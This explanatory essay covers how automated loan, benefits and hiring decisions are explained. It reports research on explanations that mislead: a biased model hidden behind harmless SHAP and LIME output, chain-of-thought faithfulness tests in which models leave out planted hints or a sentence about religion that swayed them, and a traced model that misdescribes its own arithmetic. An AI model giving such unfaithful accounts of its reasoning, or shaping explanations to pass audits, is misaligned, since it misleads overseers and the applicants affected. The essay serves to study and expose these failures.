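In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings), even for methods that people treat as interchangeable. Practitioners mostly used improvised rules to choose between the results.

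A later paper, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different things. It recommends checking that the methods use the same output, comparison and treatment of absent inputs before concluding that one of them is unstable. The man's two rankings would fail this check because they came from different comparisons.

Different methods sometimes agree. *XALIGN* (2026) compared two ways of calculating Shapley values with LIME on German credit data, and found similar patterns for the loan's length and amount and the state of the applicant's current account. This agreement makes it less likely that the patterns are a quirk of one method, but it doesn't show that the model is right. Elsewhere, the methods sometimes disagreed even about whether an input helped or hurt.

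A newer test, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), kept the method the same and varied the model. It compared models 93,510 times across 24 datasets, in cases where they made identical predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between their Shapley rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based and linear models often didn't. In an illustrative case, one model labels a defendant high-risk mainly because of prior convictions and another mainly because of age.

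This isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations, because two models can reach the same result in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. But it means that the man's shares describe only the bank's model. Another lender could refuse him just as consistently and truthfully give him a different main reason, so the first lender's advice may not help him with the second.

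In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that someone could hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. Both methods run the model on made-up mixtures of details, many of which no real applicant would have. A dishonest lender can build a model that detects these mixtures and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people, so the explanation describes the fair behaviour.

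Researchers have since found simpler ways to mislead. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ordinary choices about preparing data, such as grouping ages into bands, changed how important SHAP made an input appear, even when the trained model stayed the same. An engineer might choose the bands for convenience or to make age look unimportant.

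Günther and colleagues list further results on manipulated explanations. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues showed that a developer can design a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that year that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards. Work on manipulation continued into 2026. None of these results suggests that an applicant with only one letter could detect the manipulation.

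*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) proposes a check on how stable a model's SHAP explanations are for different groups of people. A bank that wants to test its own explanations could run the check without retraining its model.

### Models that need no second method

The bank's old points table avoids most of these problems. A typical applicant with €40,000, five years in the job and no missed payments gets 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 points. The woman who scored 49 had €30,000, one year in the job and one missed payment. Compared with the typical applicant, she lost 5 points for income, 8 for time in the job and 8 for the missed payment.

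These are also her Shapley values, because each line of the table adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the other lines contain. For any model of this kind, as Thackshanaramana explains, an input's share is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. The bank can still choose a comparison that makes its decision look good, but a woman who has the table can choose her own and work out which changes would have got her the loan.

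A model isn't necessarily readable just because it adds up separate contributions. Günther and colleagues consider models that have one curve for each input and add the results. Shapley values recover each curve's contribution exactly, but if the curve for income can jump up and down without limit, an applicant who knows the contribution at €20,000 can't infer anything about the contribution at €20,500. The applicant needs to see the curve, or at least know that it is smooth.

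A short decision tree can be as readable as a points table. Freiesleben and colleagues trained two trees on the German credit data, one limited to three questions in a row and another with no limit, which reached 16. The short tree classified 73.0% of people correctly, compared with 68.0% for the deep one. It also wrongly rejected 7.1% of good borrowers, compared with 26.4%.

This fits Rudin's argument for simple models but is weak evidence for it. Since 700 of the 1,000 people in the data were good borrowers, a lender that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The deep tree did worse than that because the researchers deliberately let it fit the quirks of its training data, so a well-built complex model would be harder for a simple model to beat.

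One of the short tree's rules rejected people with a poor current-account status who wanted to borrow for more than 31.5 months. The rule covered 83 people in the training data, and in the test data it rejected someone who was a good borrower. The rule fully and faithfully explains that rejection, even though the rejection was wrong. Because the rule is readable, someone at the bank could at least argue about whether it makes sense, or notice that it doesn't fit a particular borrower.

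### What people make of computed explanations

Many researchers favour counterfactuals because they are short and suggest an action. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the public agrees. The study used conjoint analysis, a market-research method in which people repeatedly choose between two versions of a product, in this case an explanation. Each time, participants chose between a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important factors, which also differed in length and in how specific they were.

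In the larger of two studies, 960 Americans considered either approved or refused loans, for a laptop or a house. After an approval, people clearly preferred rankings. For approved laptop loans, a ranking that listed factors both for and against scored +0.87 and the counterfactual scored −0.92, on a scale where the scores of the three formats add up to zero. After a refusal, people showed no significant preference between the formats.

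Counterfactuals were less unpopular after a refusal than after an approval, but they still weren't the favourite. The smaller study, with 216 people, found the same for refused loans. This makes sense, because a counterfactual after a refusal describes how the person could have got the loan, while one after an approval describes how they could have lost it, which few people want to know.

People also generally preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, although the difference wasn't significant for refused laptop loans. In the loan cases, they wanted specific details instead of broad categories. A bank that shortens its letters to two or three general reasons because it thinks customers prefer them may be wrong.

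Ramon and colleagues asked respondents to choose on behalf of an invented customer, so nobody was reacting to a refusal of their own. Respondents also could not check whether an explanation was true, so they could easily have preferred a misleading one.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation. In one scenario, a bank refuses a 67-year-old a loan for home renovation. Some explanations listed all the causes. Others compared the applicant with someone who got the loan, someone else who didn't, the applicant's own past or a hypothetical version of the applicant. Explanations that used a comparison were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and preferences varied with the person and the situation.

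These results suggest that a bank could combine the formats, as Yurrita and colleagues did in their loan experiment. For the man in the example, a combined letter would list his income and his three missed payments, say what they were compared with, and say that correcting either would have been enough. He could then notice the payments that weren't his and would know that removing them was worth the effort.

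An explanation's format can also affect the people who decide. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 people accept or reject loan applications with an AI's help, before and after seeing an explanation. They all saw the same four cases, two of which the AI had got wrong, but some read that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63%. Both the style of explanation and the stated accuracy had significant effects. A case worker's response to the same computed explanation may therefore depend partly on how accurate the bank has said the model is.

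## When a language model gives the reasons

A bank with a scoring model needs separate software to explain why an applicant got 40 points. If it uses a language model instead, it can ask the model for the reasons. The model will list the main factors, describe what would have changed the result, and rewrite the explanation in plainer words on request. But the model produces this text like any other, a word or part of a word at a time, and nothing in that process checks the text against what led to the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice.

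*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that participants in SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, liked that a language model could explain why each element of a calculation mattered. Caseworkers interpreted the rules inconsistently, and participants expected a model to make interpretations more consistent. The explanations would help them only if the reasons were true, which participants may find hard to judge. In the German experiment on refusal letters, even empty reasons made decisions seem fairer.

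### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Models trained to write long ones are called *reasoning models*. A model generates each word from the words before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. An explanation that someone requests afterwards can't have affected the answer, though it could still be accurate.

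An applicant would probably see neither of these, only a letter based on the model's final answer. Her bank may not see the chain of thought either. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in October 2026. The providers did not show the models' reasoning, so the researchers could assess only the text the models returned.

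### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons and compare them with the stated ones. Instead, they plant a reason of their own. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
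4. The researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests in 2025, using six kinds of hint and questions from two standard exams for AI models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful to how the model reached its answer. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off.

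Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An earlier refusal in a case file is worryingly similar to the second kind of hint.

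The same model can score very differently from one study to another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in an earlier test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). Young used more explicit hints than Anthropic and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Comparisons within a study are probably more reliable. In Chua and Evans's test, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the version of DeepSeek without reasoning training.

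Young also used a rougher measure, searching for keywords related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are usually shorter, which might explain part of the gap. This is still the most relevant result for refusal letters, because a bank that copied the final answer into its letter would often leave out an influence that the model had written down in its chain of thought.

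Training can make models disclose more. *CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven models switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Most of them made up a justification for 0, but two trained with methods aimed at faithfulness mentioned the hint, so a reader could see why they got the answer wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary test questions, without artificial hints planted in them. Reasoning models were again generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

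### What models leave out of loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. They wrote two versions of each application that differed in one detail, and looked for details that significantly shifted the decisions. They called a detail unverbalised if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

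In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the loan. Religion wasn't mentioned in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 percentage points and those who wrote formally by 4.4.

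A letter about the debt ratio would look perfectly normal, and the applicant might never learn that a sentence about religion had also mattered.

These effects are small, and the models cited many of the other details that influenced them. Altering the sentences may also have changed more than the intended detail, though Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out the versions where this seemed likely. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is fair.

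A language model's reasons can also differ between groups when its decisions don't. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models assess real US mortgage applications. The decisions of one model, Mistral, barely differed between neighbourhoods, yet it gave more reasons, and different ones, for denying applications from minority neighbourhoods. Telling models to avoid bias made them more likely to give these applicants the reason "Other", which is almost impossible to contest. A lender that checked only its approval rates would miss both problems.

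### Evidence that the reasons are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the best case for these explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make decisions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each decision. Other models then predicted each model's decision about a similar person, with and without seeing the explanation.

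The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79%, that is a gain of 9 out of a possible 30 percentage points, a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Some of this benefit may come from any sensible explanation, whoever writes it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they seem to contain a little information that other models lack.

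Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also think hint tests are becoming less useful, because hints influence newer models less often. Their results don't contradict the loan experiments, since an explanation can describe the main factors well and still omit a smaller one. But as with imitations of a scoring model, an applicant can't tell whether her own explanation is misleading.

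### Looking inside the model

Specialists can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given question, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed some features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the trace predicted.

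One question was 36 + 59. The trace showed two calculations side by side. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

That reasoning correctly justifies the answer of 95 but misdescribes how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The mismatch does no harm here because anyone can check the sum, but it would matter more for a judgement that is harder to check.

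In another case, the user suggested a final answer to a calculation that was too hard for the model. The trace showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would lead to it, but its written reasoning presented that number as a step towards the answer. In other cases, the traced steps are sensible. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication not mentioned in the question, and these led it to suggest asking about visual disturbances.

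Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's computation and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but even those traces captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That quarter is a share of the prompts tried, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much of the model's behaviour has been explained.

These methods have since improved. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended tracing to attention, the part of a model that moves information between words, which earlier traces had left unexplained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe activations in ordinary language. A second model reconstructed the activations from these descriptions, accounting for 60% to 80% of their variation. The descriptions usually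 get the theme right but can include invented details, such as a king who wasn't in the original text.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls its own explanations of a model's behaviour incomplete. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that many behaviours remain unexplained and that detailed tracing can take an impractical amount of computing for the most advanced models. Like Rudin, they warn that an imitation can match a model's output without matching how the model produced it. For now, a benefits office can't expect a trace of an individual refusal to explain it reliably.

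### One benefits decision

Suppose a benefits office pays food support to single people with incomes of up to €1,200 a month. A man earns €1,050 and gets €250 from his sister each month. Under the rules, regular gifts count as income but loans don't. His file contains a letter from his sister calling the money a loan, and an old note by a caseworker that reads "probably hiding income".

A language model reads the file and recommends refusal. The letter it drafts explains that his income is €1,300 because his sister's payments are gifts, but doesn't mention the note.

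This letter may be all he ever sees. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) observes that in California's food assistance programme, such a letter is often the only publicly visible justification for how the agency applied the rules. It proposes software that checks the stated reason against the written law. The check could catch a wrong income limit, but it wouldn't show whether the note had influenced the model.

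The office could test the note's effect by running the model many times with the note and many times without it, since its answers vary. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 44 of 50 runs with the note and 8 of 50 without it. Then the note clearly made refusal more likely, even though the letter doesn't mention it.

If the office has kept the right records and done this test, a human explainer could truthfully tell the man:

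- which documents and rules the model received, and what the office asked it to do
- what the model recommended and the reasons it wrote, as long as the explainer doesn't present them as a record of how it reached the result
- that removing the note reduced refusals from 44 in 50 to 8 in 50
- what a member of staff checked, and why that person decided the payments were gifts, if someone really did decide this
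- that nobody at the office knows exactly how the model weighed the sister's letter

The model's letter didn't mention the note, but the note could still have played a part in the refusal, so the explainer couldn't truthfully say that it hadn't. The explainer also couldn't truthfully call the refusal a caseworker's judgement if the caseworker had only forwarded the draft.

The test has to happen soon after the decision. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no change in the model's name. An office that reran the man's case a few months later might be testing a different model from the one that recommended refusal.

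### Written criteria and cited evidence

The office could also give the model a much smaller job. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a design for checking medical bills. Fixed rules settle everything that depends only on structured data, such as whether two billing codes exclude each other. A language model handles questions that require reading the medical notes, and it receives only the material required for each question. The software keeps a quotation as evidence only if the exact words appear in the notes, and it records a basis for every result.

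In the man's case, ordinary code would add up his income and compare it with the limit. The model would answer one question, whether his sister's payments are gifts or loans, and quote the passage it relied on. If it didn't provide a valid quotation, the case would go to a caseworker.

If the office gives the model the sister's letter but not the old note, the explainer can truthfully say that the note didn't affect the model's answer. They can also explain the arithmetic exactly and show the man that his refusal depended on a single finding. He can then dispute that finding, perhaps with bank statements that show repayments.

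The quotation doesn't prove why the model reached that finding. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the answer, from a faithful one, which the answer depended on. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can give the answer without using any document, then cite one that happens to agree. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training models to get the answers right didn't fix this. So the model might quote the sister's words "pay me back when you can" without having relied on them. The man can still argue that those words describe a loan, which he couldn't do if the office had given him only a conclusion.

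Real benefit rules also contain exceptions to exceptions. Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells an alternative, tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In the other seven, it rejected someone who qualified, and it repeated the error in all ten further attempts at each case. A prompt that warned about the problem reduced the wrongful rejections to four but led the model to accept 20 people who didn't qualify. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, and newer models may well make fewer.

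In their alternative, a language model translates the law into code, experts test the code, and ordinary software applies it to each case. The office can then trace exactly how the rules led to a result. Someone or something still has to decide whether the payments are a loan. If the code required a written contract for a loan but the law didn't, the office would wrongly refuse everyone in the man's position, even though its explanations would accurately describe how the code reached each refusal.

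## What affected people ask, and what engineers can see

A refused applicant may want an exception rather than an accurate account of the rules. The man in the benefits case might accept that his sister's payments count as income and still ask the office to overlook them because he was ill and behind on his heating bill. A survey with fixed answers can easily miss a request like that, but interviews and workshops let people raise it themselves.

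### Asking for an exception

For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with a total of 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. Participants spent about an hour learning about AI, then discussed its possible use in stroke diagnosis, job applicant screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. For each use they compared three systems, some more accurate and others easier to explain, appeal or oversee.

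Many participants thought AI was good at applying fixed criteria but bad at judging anything the criteria left out. An American pointed out that medical bills from a child's fall out of a tree can upset the rest of a family's finances. Some participants wanted a human because they could negotiate with one. A British participant who met only some of the criteria for a job would have liked to offer the employer a month's trial.

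Woodruff and colleagues call this *negotiability*, the ability to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the established criteria. It differs from correcting a mistake. Suppose the woman who scored 49 really did miss the payment, because she was in hospital. Her record and score are correct, so she has nothing to correct. She would learn from a letter with the true reasons that the missed payment lowered her score by 8 points, but she would need someone with the authority to disregard it. A reviewer who only checks for errors would have to confirm the refusal.

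Some participants valued human inconsistency. Two Americans had noticed that a credit card company's answer "depends on who you get on the phone". A participant in Germany worried that if every employer used the same AI, sending a hundred or a thousand applications would make no difference.

Of everything people said they wanted, this is probably the hardest to provide through a better explanation. It also allows favouritism. One participant imagined a bank manager in the Old West who lends to people whose families he knows, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Woodruff and colleagues accept that organisations automate partly to prevent this. A bank could publish a list of acceptable excuses, such as a hospital stay, but these would become criteria too, and somebody would soon have an excuse that wasn't on the list.

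Participants mostly wanted explanations for practical reasons, such as finding wrong data, preparing an appeal or improving their chances next time. Some also saw an explanation as a sign of respect. Few thought they would need one for a parking fine or a red-light ticket, where the reason is obvious.

They disagreed about whether an appeal could replace an explanation. One American was happy to choose the most accurate system without understanding it, as long as they could appeal the score and discuss it with someone. Others replied, in effect, that nobody can appeal without knowing what to appeal against. A small number preferred a less accurate system because mistakes are harder to overturn when everyone knows the system is usually right, a reason the polls on accuracy didn't cover.

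The workshops are better evidence of what people might ask for than of how many would ask for it. The scenarios were hypothetical, most participants didn't see them as common in their daily lives, and the researchers sometimes exaggerated the trade-offs to start a discussion.

### Help with understanding, contesting and responsibility

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes what they would do if an AI system flagged them. The researchers again used the Amsterdam holiday-rental system. Each participant read a letter warning them about an illegal rental and a possible fine of up to €21,750, and then an information sheet about the system.

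All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet included a feature attribution, which gave weights of +3.87 to the street code, +2.5 to whether the report was anonymous and +0.63 to the floor area, but this didn't help. One participant asked for the concrete reason and added, "Don't give me these numbers." People wanted to know which rule they had broken and to see the city's evidence, and many would have accepted a warning if the city could show them that evidence.

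The numbers still have some value, because they show that the street and the type of report counted for more than anything about the property. A letter about the rental rules would have left that out. But a homeowner needs some technical knowledge to use that information. Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how the system worked, because they couldn't see how it would help their case. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the weights, the choice of data and the way the city had developed the system. Others began to doubt the system only when they imagined that they hadn't rented out their home at all, something that would be hard to prove.

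Participants also wanted help contesting the decision. They generally preferred a human reviewer, ideally one who would listen and understood AI. Many also wanted an independent third party, because the city knew much more than they did. Some hoped to find other people who had received the same letter. This makes sense, because fifty wrong warnings on the same street may be stronger evidence of a fault in the system than one.

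Third, participants asked for someone to take responsibility. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One thought that if the city had outsourced the system, the contractor would have to fix it, but the city should still answer to the citizen, who might not know that a contractor exists.

All 21 participants had a degree, and a third knew a lot about AI, so they were probably better equipped to question the system than most people who might get such a letter. A few admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview.

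### Patients who leave the understanding to their doctor

In medicine, some people want an explanation to be available but don't want to hear all of it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, Gundlack, Negash and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 35 patients in Germany, aged 23 to 92. Some patients thought it essential to understand an AI's result themselves, while others felt they lacked the medical and technical knowledge or were content to trust their doctor.

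Patients expected more of doctors, who they thought should know roughly how a system works and what data it relies on, and be able to interpret its results. One 30-year-old would have little confidence in a doctor who accepted an AI's answer without knowing why. If the doctor and the AI disagreed, patients didn't want to have to choose between them. Not everyone agreed that doctors need to understand the system; one 50-year-old argued that a doctor has studied medicine, not computer science.

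These patients, too, were mostly discussing imagined situations, but their answers suggest that a human explainer could also understand the system on someone else's behalf. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly treats explaining AI as teamwork, in which a human intermediary may pass explanations on to the people affected. It adds that organisations have to allow enough time for this.

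The intermediary also has to understand the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, found that explanations consistently made analysts more confident but didn't improve their performance. A patient or borrower who relies on a confident expert may not notice that the expert's judgment is no better.

### Who uses the explanation tools

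Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Where organisations used tools to explain individual outputs, the most common users were the engineers who had built the model and wanted to find its faults. Experts such as loan officers came next, and the tools rarely reached the people affected.

One organisation helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Risk analysts checked the Shapley values before a model's launch, and loan officers could see them afterwards. Customer support staff could use them to answer questions, but applicants didn't see them directly. Bhatt and colleagues give "55% of the decision was decided by your age" as an example of what such an explanation might look like, and an applicant who was told this might reasonably complain to a regulator.

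An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long, and it kept picking out a few very unusual drivers who influenced everyone's results. Other organisations worried that explanations would reveal private data, or reflect coincidences in the data unless an expert caught them first, and many had never decided what an explanation was for.

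More recent evidence suggests that the problem remains. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Eighteen had wanted to debug a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 15 didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Still, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful.

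This survey was small and its respondents weren't the people interviewed earlier, so it can't show how much practice has changed since those interviews. Twenty respondents also named increasing trust as a goal, and some of them may have had customers in mind. But researchers still focus little on the people who receive explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues estimate that 77% of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed a new method, and 11% included a user study. They used a language model to classify the papers and left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

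Company policy may not be enough to change this. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) describes 22 interviews at the BBC, whose official AI principles included explainability. Teams interpreted and applied the principle differently.

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested the effect of policy in two experiments with 194 developers on a graduate course. The developers wrote explanations for a device that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Some received a one-sentence policy on explanations and others a detailed list of requirements, but this made little difference. In the second experiment, stricter enforcement made developers follow the policy more closely, but most of their explanations still didn't suit the nurses and patients they were meant for. The developers could produce technical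 explanations well enough, but tended to write them for people like themselves.

They had only brief training in explanation and no help from designers or medical staff, so a company with both could do better. Developers may also overestimate how much a number explains. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people three robots that took identical actions but explained them differently. One robot gave only the numbers behind each choice. People put unwarranted faith in the numbers whether or not they had a background in AI, but those with the background were more prone to it.

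### What stops on the way to the applicant

*Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a dashboard where a developer can explore imaginary cases and fairness tests. The table lists what an engineer may be able to inspect and what typically happens to it.

| What an engineer may inspect | What typically reaches the affected person | Why the rest stops |
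|---|---|---|
| Training data | A general description, at most | Privacy: it contains other people's records |
| Code and settings | Perhaps a notice that the organisation uses AI | Secrecy, fear of gaming, and uselessness to most laypeople |
| Test results | Perhaps an overall accuracy figure | Secrecy, and they don't explain an individual case |
| Logs of each decision | The result, and sometimes the data used | The cost of storing and searching them, and security |
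| Feature attributions | A few general reasons, if any | The cost of expert checks, fear of gaming, and numbers that mean little to a layperson |
| Model versions | Nothing | Uselessness to a layperson, and sometimes nobody recorded them |

Some of these reasons are better than others. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the training data, but not to withhold the applicant's own record from her. Most people couldn't use the code, but an expert acting for them might be able to.

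Gaming is a risk when a model relies on something easy to fake, such as keywords in a CV. It is a weaker reason not to tell borrowers that missed payments count against them, since the bank presumably wants them to pay on time. Secrecy also doesn't prevent all gaming. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes research in which some job candidates could game hiring systems while others didn't know that automated screening existed. Keeping the criteria secret may mostly help candidates with good contacts.

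Test results may be more useful to laypeople than organisations assume. Nahar and colleagues report that end users tend not to want detailed technical explanations. They care more about whether a model is being used at all, what data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it. Some of the workshop participants said they could do without an explanation if someone had verified the system's accuracy.

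### When another company holds the records

A bank that built its own model can at least look for the missing records. But many deployers buy their systems, and Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may contain an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents retrieved or the cut-off that applied.

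Suppliers may withhold what they know about a system's risks, most likely for commercial reasons, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Sometimes the suppliers themselves don't know, because a problem appears only when one company's product interacts with another's. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also observes that few or no standards exist for tracing and explaining a decision across several organisations.

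Suppose a woman with five years' experience applies for a payroll job, and four companies besides the employer handle her application:

1. A recruitment website stores her CV, which is laid out in two columns.
2. A second company's software extracts the facts from it. The software misreads the dates and records two years' experience.
3. A third company scores candidates. It adds its own instructions, including one to prefer people who stay in their jobs for a long time, and sends everything to a language model.
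4. A fourth company runs the language model, which returns a score of 61 out of 100.
5. The employer has set the cut-off at 65, so she automatically gets a rejection email.

She asks why she was rejected. The employer's HR officer can see the score, the cut-off and a summary that mentions limited experience. The officer passes on this explanation in good faith, but it is wrong. The extraction company doesn't know that she was rejected, the scoring company never saw her original CV, and the company running the model doesn't know the cut-off. The scoring company and the company running the model could honestly report that their own systems were working normally. The extraction company made the mistake, but would have to discover it before it could report it.

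The employer may not know about the instruction on long service either. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that every organisation in such a chain can add instructions that the others never see. If the scores are biased, the employer can't tell whether the cause is its own instructions, somebody else's, or the combination. The scoring company might refuse to disclose its instructions, claiming they are a trade secret. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that employers often get only high-level summaries of the tools they are legally responsible for.

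Suppose everyone cooperates. A month later, the scoring company corrects her experience to five years and runs her application again, and she scores 71. But the fourth company has updated its model in the meantime, and the new version gives her 66 even with the wrong dates. Both scores are above the cut-off, so they don't show whether the misread dates lost her the interview. To find that out, someone would have to run the corrected application through the old model, which may no longer be available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes the same difficulty for fairness audits, where the deploying firm is responsible for the system but the provider controls the model and can change it without the firm noticing.

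The employer can still put things right by inviting her to an interview, since she passes with the correct dates, but it can't fully explain the original rejection to her.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even with full cooperation, no single company could see enough to audit the whole system. Their argument is persuasive for discrimination, which may show up only across thousands of applicants. But the applicant's own problem was much easier to find, because she would have spotted the wrong dates in seconds if the employer had sent her the facts the software extracted. She wouldn't have needed to see any code, weights or model versions.

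The extracted facts wouldn't have shown the instruction about long service, which might count against people who took time off to raise children. To explain its effect, the employer would need the instructions and model version used for each decision, and would have to secure access to them when it buys the system. If it waits until a rejected applicant asks why, the suppliers will have little reason to hand them over and may not have kept them.

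## What the law makes organisations explain

The leading European case on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet, a business that specialises in such assessments, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

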